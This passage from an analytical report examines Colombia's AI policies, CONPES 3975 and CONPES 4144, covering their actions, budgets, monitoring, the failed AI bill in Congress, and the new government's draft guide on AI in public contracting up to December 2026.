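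The plan's most direct attempt to get agencies to use AI was a set of trials in public services. From June 2020 to December 2022, MinTIC was to develop "exercises" that would improve services, create new ones and support decisions. The policy did not specify the services, the agencies or the number of trials. It also did not require MinTIC to compare a system with the procedure it replaced, or to publish the results. Presidential Directive 03 set rules for AI projects in March 2021, but nine months later MinTIC was behind schedule with the trials that were supposed to produce such projects.

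In a neighbouring action, the council told MinTIC to carry out a plan for developing technological solutions to problems such as corruption, crime and poor education, with universities, companies and civil society taking part. MinTIC's *Plan de Fomento Conpes 3975 de 2022* appears to be the response, but its justification refers to training and to encouraging a culture of innovation in public management. These may help officials develop solutions later, but they are less direct than what the council ordered.

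### Measuring the use of AI in public bodies

About 30% of public bodies had set up innovation laboratories for experimenting with AI, according to an internal MinTIC estimate that Bonilla Prieto and colleagues cite from the DNP's July 2025 guidance. The figure seems high, since only 25 bodies had met the development plan's test of digital transformation three years earlier. The estimate comes with no definition of a laboratory and no number of bodies surveyed. It also measures experimentation rather than use, since a body may have a laboratory but no AI system in service, or use a commercial chatbot without having a laboratory.

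The procurement study instead identifies contracts from 2020 to 2024 that include AI components. Contracts are better evidence than an estimate because they record a purchase, a price and a buyer, but they don't show exactly how many systems there are. One contract can cover several systems, and the method misses those that agencies build themselves or receive free. The study also defines AI broadly, including algorithms, data mining and expert systems (which follow rules written by specialists) as well as machine learning and chatbots. A rise in such contracts could partly reflect suppliers describing ordinary software as AI.

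Neither method shows whether the systems worked. To show that, agencies would have to publish what each system was for, how it performed and how it affected people. The voluntary register in the ethical framework was supposed to provide some of this information. In 2025 the inspector general's office and the ombudsman issued stricter rules in Joint Directive 007, which sets minimum standards of algorithmic transparency and requires specific clauses in public contracts that involve algorithmic systems. An agency that follows the directive has to address transparency when it buys a system, while it can still reject a supplier that will not disclose how the product works.

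### Whether the policy caused the adoption

Public bodies clearly bought AI after 2019, but there is little reason to credit CONPES 3975 for most of those purchases. The 2019 diagnosis did not count public AI systems, so there is no baseline for measuring an increase. A year before the plan ended, the action most likely to have put AI into public services was behind schedule, and so was the work on the data those services would need.

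The pandemic is a strong alternative explanation for the growth in digital government. The DNP attributed the rise in digital transactions partly to Covid-19, which forced citizens and businesses online, and partly to the convenience of electronic commerce and the government's programmes to promote it. AI products also improved greatly during the period the procurement study covered, and agencies would probably have bought some without any national policy.

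The policy may still have had an indirect effect, because it gave ministries a mandate to spend time on AI and led to documents, such as the ethical framework, that officials could consult when planning a project. The best evidence for a larger effect would be a working system that an agency could trace to one of MinTIC's trials, with results from before and after the agency introduced it.

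## The 2024 roadmap and CONPES 4144, the AI policy of 2025, up to December 2026

CONPES 3975 ended in December 2022, and the council did not approve another AI policy until 14 February 2025. By then Gustavo Petro had succeeded Iván Duque as president. His development plan promoted digital technology in general, and a national digital strategy for 2023–2026 included wider access to AI as one of its themes. In 2023 the presidency, the DNP, MinTIC, MinCiencias and the foreign ministry formed a group to coordinate their work on AI. CONPES later described the group as informal and admitted that Colombia still had no formal framework for governing AI.

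### The roadmap of February 2024

In February 2024, MinCiencias published its *Hoja de ruta para el desarrollo y aplicación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia*, a roadmap of "innovation routes" for adopting AI ethically and sustainably. It carries less weight than a CONPES document because one ministry's plan cannot commit the others, and it has no equivalent of the twice-yearly reports that ministries must send the DNP under a CONPES policy.

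According to CONPES, the roadmap called for effective governance structures. These would settle Colombia's position in international bodies, support research on the ethics and regulation of AI, develop new ethical standards, involve more people in policy decisions, set up ethical audits and teach AI ethics.

CONPES 4144 took up much of this list, but not the audits. It directed the presidency to write or adopt rules, ethical guidelines or codes of practice for national public bodies in 2025, and gave the education ministry until 2027 to encourage universities to teach ethics in AI-related degrees. One line of action calls for mechanisms to verify that AI systems follow ethical principles, but its three actions are the presidency's rules, recommendations for private organisations and a strategy for involving local governments. None makes anyone responsible for auditing an AI system, even though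 the council had complained in the same document that Colombia could not verify whether anyone applied the 2021 ethical framework.

### From the August 2024 draft to the approved policy

The government held more than 15 working groups on the new policy, with 150 representatives of public bodies, companies, universities, international organisations and civil society. They produced over 200 proposals. CONPES gives these totals but does not state how many of the proposals became actions. Camacho Gutiérrez had made a similar complaint about the ethical framework.

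The second draft of CONPES 4144, dated 6 August 2024, already had the six axes of the final policy. It had no chapters on monitoring, funding or recommendations to ministries, so it did not yet show what the policy would cost. Its title page named the DNP, MinTIC, MinCiencias and "other entities", while the approved version names eight bodies, including the defence, labour, commerce and education ministries.

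The final text also changed the risk axis, adding mental harm from AI systems to the physical harm covered in the draft. It proposes to reduce violations of privacy rather than "monitor" them, though the actions under that heading are more modest than the new wording. The SIC is to compare data protection rules abroad and recommend updates in 2025, then publish a yearly report on harm to privacy from 2026 to 2030. It will base the report on security incidents in its register of databases, so the report could miss a company that misused personal data without a breach.

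### The diagnosis

CONPES had far more evidence on AI in 2025 than in 2019. In the official form that public bodies use to report on their management, 23.82% of 5,034 bodies reported using AI in digital innovation in 2022. CONPES gives this as 1,119 bodies, but 23.82% of 5,034 is 1,199. It warned against relying on the figure because the bodies assessed themselves, only three of the form's 436 fields dealt with AI, and some of the tools the bodies named were not AI.

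The council also cites a 2023 study in which Gutiérrez and Muñoz Cadena identified 113 automated decision systems in the public sector, only some of which use AI. Researchers can easily miss systems that agencies do not publicise, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many bodies overstated their use of AI.

For companies, the council cites a 2020 study that put AI adoption at 9.7% of large firms, 2.4% of small and medium-sized ones and 0.7% of microenterprises. In a 2022 IBM survey, the main barriers were limited knowledge (26%), a lack of tools (24%) and high prices (21%). Both predate the spread of generative AI, which made AI much easier for small businesses to try, so they were poor evidence of how companies used it by 2025.

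The council makes a weaker case for AI in particular sectors. It usually describes a serious problem and then asserts that AI could help. For example, it links physical inactivity to 12.1% of deaths in Colombia and suggests, without evidence, that adding AI to the sports ministry's information system could get people to exercise more.

### Six axes and 106 actions

The table gives the budget for each axis and the number of actions by a count of the text, with one example of each.

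| Axis | Actions | Million pesos | Share | Example, with lead body and final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and governance | 6 | 634 | 0.1% | Governance model for AI (presidency, 2025) |
| Data and infrastructure | 30 | 284,148 | 59% | National computing strategy for large AI models (MinTIC, 2030) |
| Research | 6 | 11,160 | 2% | Joint funding calls for AI projects (MinCiencias, 2026) |
| Skills | 14 | 18,522 | 4% | AI training and literacy for the population (MinTIC, 2030) |
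| Risk mitigation | 21 | 7,759 | 2% | Campaign on gender-based digital violence, including deepfakes (communications regulator, 2027) |
| Adoption | 29 | 157,050 | 33% | AI for LegalAPP, a legal guidance tool (justice ministry, 2028) |
| **Total** | **106** | **479,273** | | |

Several actions in CONPES 4144 take up work that CONPES 3975 had left unfinished or uncertain. Under the 2019 policy, MinTIC was to write guidelines on data trusts, and the presidency now had to set one up by 2026. MinCiencias had to create a national advisory council of AI experts in 2025, similar to the international council that was still a draft in 2022. The labour ministry again had to study how technology affects employment, this time by 2026. MinTIC, which had been late with its trials of AI in public services, is to help public bodies test and prototype AI from 2026 to 2030.

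The adoption axis is the most concrete because it calls for systems that someone could later check, rather than plans or studies. The health ministry has until 2028 to build AI systems that improve the supply of medicines, with priority for rural areas and people on low incomes. The mines and energy ministry is to use AI by 2029 to monitor prices in the wholesale electricity market.

### The axis on risks

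The risk axis is the largest substantive change from the 2019 policy. CONPES 3975 mentioned discrimination, privacy and job losses, and ordered standards for inclusion and a cybersecurity policy, but it had no objective devoted to preventing harm. The new axis also covers false information, intellectual property, mental health, AI's energy use, and the rights of ethnic minorities and LGBTIQ+ people.

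The measures are mostly studies, guidelines and awareness campaigns, and some come late. The presidency's campaign to help citizens recognise false information from AI starts in 2028, two years after the 2026 presidential election. The presidency's guidelines and training for public bodies on using AI safely run from 2027 to 2030, although the council wanted those bodies to adopt more AI from 2025. Under three other actions, which are worded nearly identically, MinTIC is to write or update digital security models.

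The council cannot bind companies, but without a new law it could have told ministries to assess the risks of their own systems before using them.

### Governance and monitoring

MinTIC and MinCiencias lead the policy. The presidency had to define the governance model in 2025 and then formalise it in a legal instrument. The model was to include companies, universities, civil society and local governments. It also had to provide ways to measure the policy's ethical impact and its effect on fundamental rights.

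The plan divides computing among four bodies, which shows why coordination matters. The presidency has a strategy for AI infrastructure in the public sector. MinTIC has one for national computing capacity and another for regional data centres. MinCiencias must encourage very large data centres, and the mines and energy ministry has its own computing strategy, which closely copies the wording of MinTIC's. The four could end up planning for the same machines. The governance model was meant to prevent this kind of overlap, but the ministries were due to start most of this work in the same year that the presidency was designing the model.

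Each body reports twice a year, as under CONPES 3975. CONPES 4144 states that there will be eight reports but lists twelve cut-off dates, from June 2025 to December 2030, which fits a six-year plan. The council also asked the DNP to collect the information and publicise the progress of the actions.

### The budget compared with 2019

The 2025 policy has 106 actions and an estimated cost of 479,273 million pesos (roughly US$115 million at the exchange rate of the time), compared with 63 actions and 121,619 million pesos for CONPES 3975. Averaged over the calendar years in each plan, the 2025 policy comes to about 79,900 million pesos a year from 2025 to 2030, 2.6 times the 30,400 million a year from 2019 to 2022. But CONPES 3975 began in November 2019, and over the three years or so that it actually ran, its average was closer to 38,600 million a year, which makes the increase about twofold.

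These sums are nominal, so inflation explains part of the rise. The earlier budget also covered all digital transformation and did not separate out AI. The new budget has the same problem to a lesser degree, because ten of its 30 actions on data and infrastructure concern general matters such as radio spectrum, internet access and a measure of digital poverty, and the council does not give their cost separately. Planned spending on AI itself has almost certainly grown, but the amount can't be worked out from these totals.

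Ethics and governance receive 634 million pesos over six years, about US$150,000. This small sum does not necessarily mean that the government neglected the subject, because writing rules and convening a council mostly take officials' time, which ordinary budgets pay for. But the sum would not pay for regular checks on AI systems across thousands of public bodies.

The council asked ministries to prioritize the policy's actions within their own spending limits but, as in 2019, did not guarantee the funds.

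### Progress and criticism

By a count of the text, 19 of the 106 actions were due by the end of 2025, including five of the six on ethics and governance, and another 29 are due by the end of 2026. In August 2026, Harold Castilla Devoz wrote in his Semana column *Colombia tiene documentos sobre IA, lo que no tiene es una política* that there was no public progress report on CONPES 4144. Three of the cut-off dates had passed by then. Ministries may have been carrying out the plan and reporting to the DNP, but outsiders could not tell which actions they had finished.

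Castilla Devoz mainly argues that Colombia has documents about AI but no real policy, because a policy "decides and pays". His strongest evidence is the budget of MinCiencias, one of the two ministries leading the plan, which fell from about 267,000 million pesos in 2025 to just over 120,000 million in the draft budget for 2026. He adds that Colombia spends about 0.3% of its GDP on research and development, compared with an OECD average of 2.71%.

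He overstates the first half of his case. CONPES 4144 names an owner and a date for nearly every action and estimates the cost, and its research axis has its own funding, whereas the 2019 table allocated nothing to Colciencias. His criticism about funding is harder to answer, because the research axis averages only 1,860 million pesos a year, which is tiny compared with the cut to the ministry's whole budget. MinCiencias could protect its AI projects and still lose many of the researchers and programmes they depend on.

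His figures on schools raise a similar doubt about the skills axis. He reports that 21,343 school sites have no internet and 5,450 have no electricity, while teachers and pupils already use AI without training or binding guidance from the education ministry. The council planned for part of this. A programme to deliver computers runs to 2030, alongside the expansion of school connections. The education ministry must also add a section on AI to its guide to safe technology use by 2026, but the section will not be binding and will be of little use to schools without electricity.

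*Colombia se mantiene cuarta en adopción de inteligencia artificial en la región* (Salazar Gaitán, 2026) reported that the regional AI index ranked Colombia fourth of 20 countries in October 2026. Its position was the same as in 2025, and its score was one point higher. So small a gain in one year is no evidence for or against the policy, especially since companies can adopt AI without state help.

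### The AI bill

Binding rules for companies would have to come from Congress, and the attempt to pass a general AI law failed under Petro. According to Semana, the bill lapsed once and its backers filed it again. The president then sent Congress a message of urgency, asking legislators to deal with it quickly, but in May 2026 the bill was still at its first debate.

Congress shelved the bill on 19 June 2026 without a vote. The bill had combined more than thirteen proposals on AI, and within a month at least three new general bills were going through Congress separately, according to Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos*. Lozano (2026), in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley*, also emphasised that Congress had let the bill fail without debate or a vote.

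Castilla Devoz counted ten AI bills in the 2024–2025 session, of which Congress passed one and shelved nine. Congress also shelved a reform of the data protection law, and a bill on state data got no further than its third debate. CONPES 4144 had assigned the SIC to study how to update data protection for AI, but the SIC can only recommend changes to the law, which Congress would have to pass.

Even without a general AI law, obligations come from Colombia's laws on personal data, transparency and administrative procedure, and from the Constitutional Court's rulings on AI. Decision T-067 of 2025, for instance, dealt with algorithmic transparency and explainability. These rules give citizens some protection, but people have to work out how laws written for other purposes apply to an AI system, and may need to go to court to do so.

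### The government since August 2026

President Abelardo de la Espriella took office in August 2026. In his inaugural speech he promised to prioritize education in AI, programming, data science and robotics, but Castilla Devoz noted that he gave no figures, targets or budget. That omission was reasonable in a first speech. By the end of the month, AI regulation was on the new government's agenda and again before Congress, according to Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026).

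On 18 September De la Espriella met David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nu, for more than three hours in Barranquilla. Radio Santa Fe's *De La Espriella proyecta convertir a Colombia en el primer país* (2026) reported that De la Espriella then promised to make AI a "state policy" and Colombia the first AI-native country in Latin America. He named Vélez his main adviser on AI, an unpaid role. Murcia's *David Vélez será asesor ad honorem del Gobierno para impulsar la IA* (2026) reported that one of the goals was a "smaller, efficient and modern" state.

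In Colombian politics, a state policy is one that outlasts the government that adopted it. CONPES 4144 qualifies on paper, since Petro's government approved it and it runs to the end of 2030, beyond De la Espriella's term. To carry it out, the new president would have to provide money and someone with the authority to make ministries meet their deadlines. An unpaid adviser can only press for these. The aim of a smaller state might speed up the use of AI in government offices, but it could also leave fewer officials to supervise the systems.

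The new government's most specific step so far is a draft guide on AI in public contracting, which Colombia Compra Eficiente published in late November. The agency wants AI to operate in contracting processes, according to El Espectador's *Gobierno busca integrar la IA a la contratación estatal* (2026). The draft covers both the purchase of AI and its everyday use in contracting. Semana's *Así es como el gobierno utilizará la IA para facilitar las contrataciones* (2026) describes four main elements:

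- permanent human supervision
- a classification of systems by how critical they are
- controls on the governance of data
- a bank of model contract clauses

The clauses may matter most while Colombia has no AI law, because an agency can write a duty into a contract and enforce it against the supplier. For example, a hospital buying a system to schedule appointments could require the company to explain how the system ranks patients. The clauses protect people only when the state is the buyer, and only if officials know enough to choose the right ones and check that the supplier complies.

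Colombia Compra Eficiente has until the end of 2026 to issue the guidelines that CONPES 4144 ordered. The public can comment until 10 December, according to Pulzo's *Colombia propone guía para regular el uso de inteligencia artificial* (2026). That leaves the agency three weeks to finish the text.

CONPES 4144 appears to remain in force as of early December 2026. The draft guide lists it among the instruments that apply to AI in public contracts, so at least one agency under De la Espriella still treats it as current policy.
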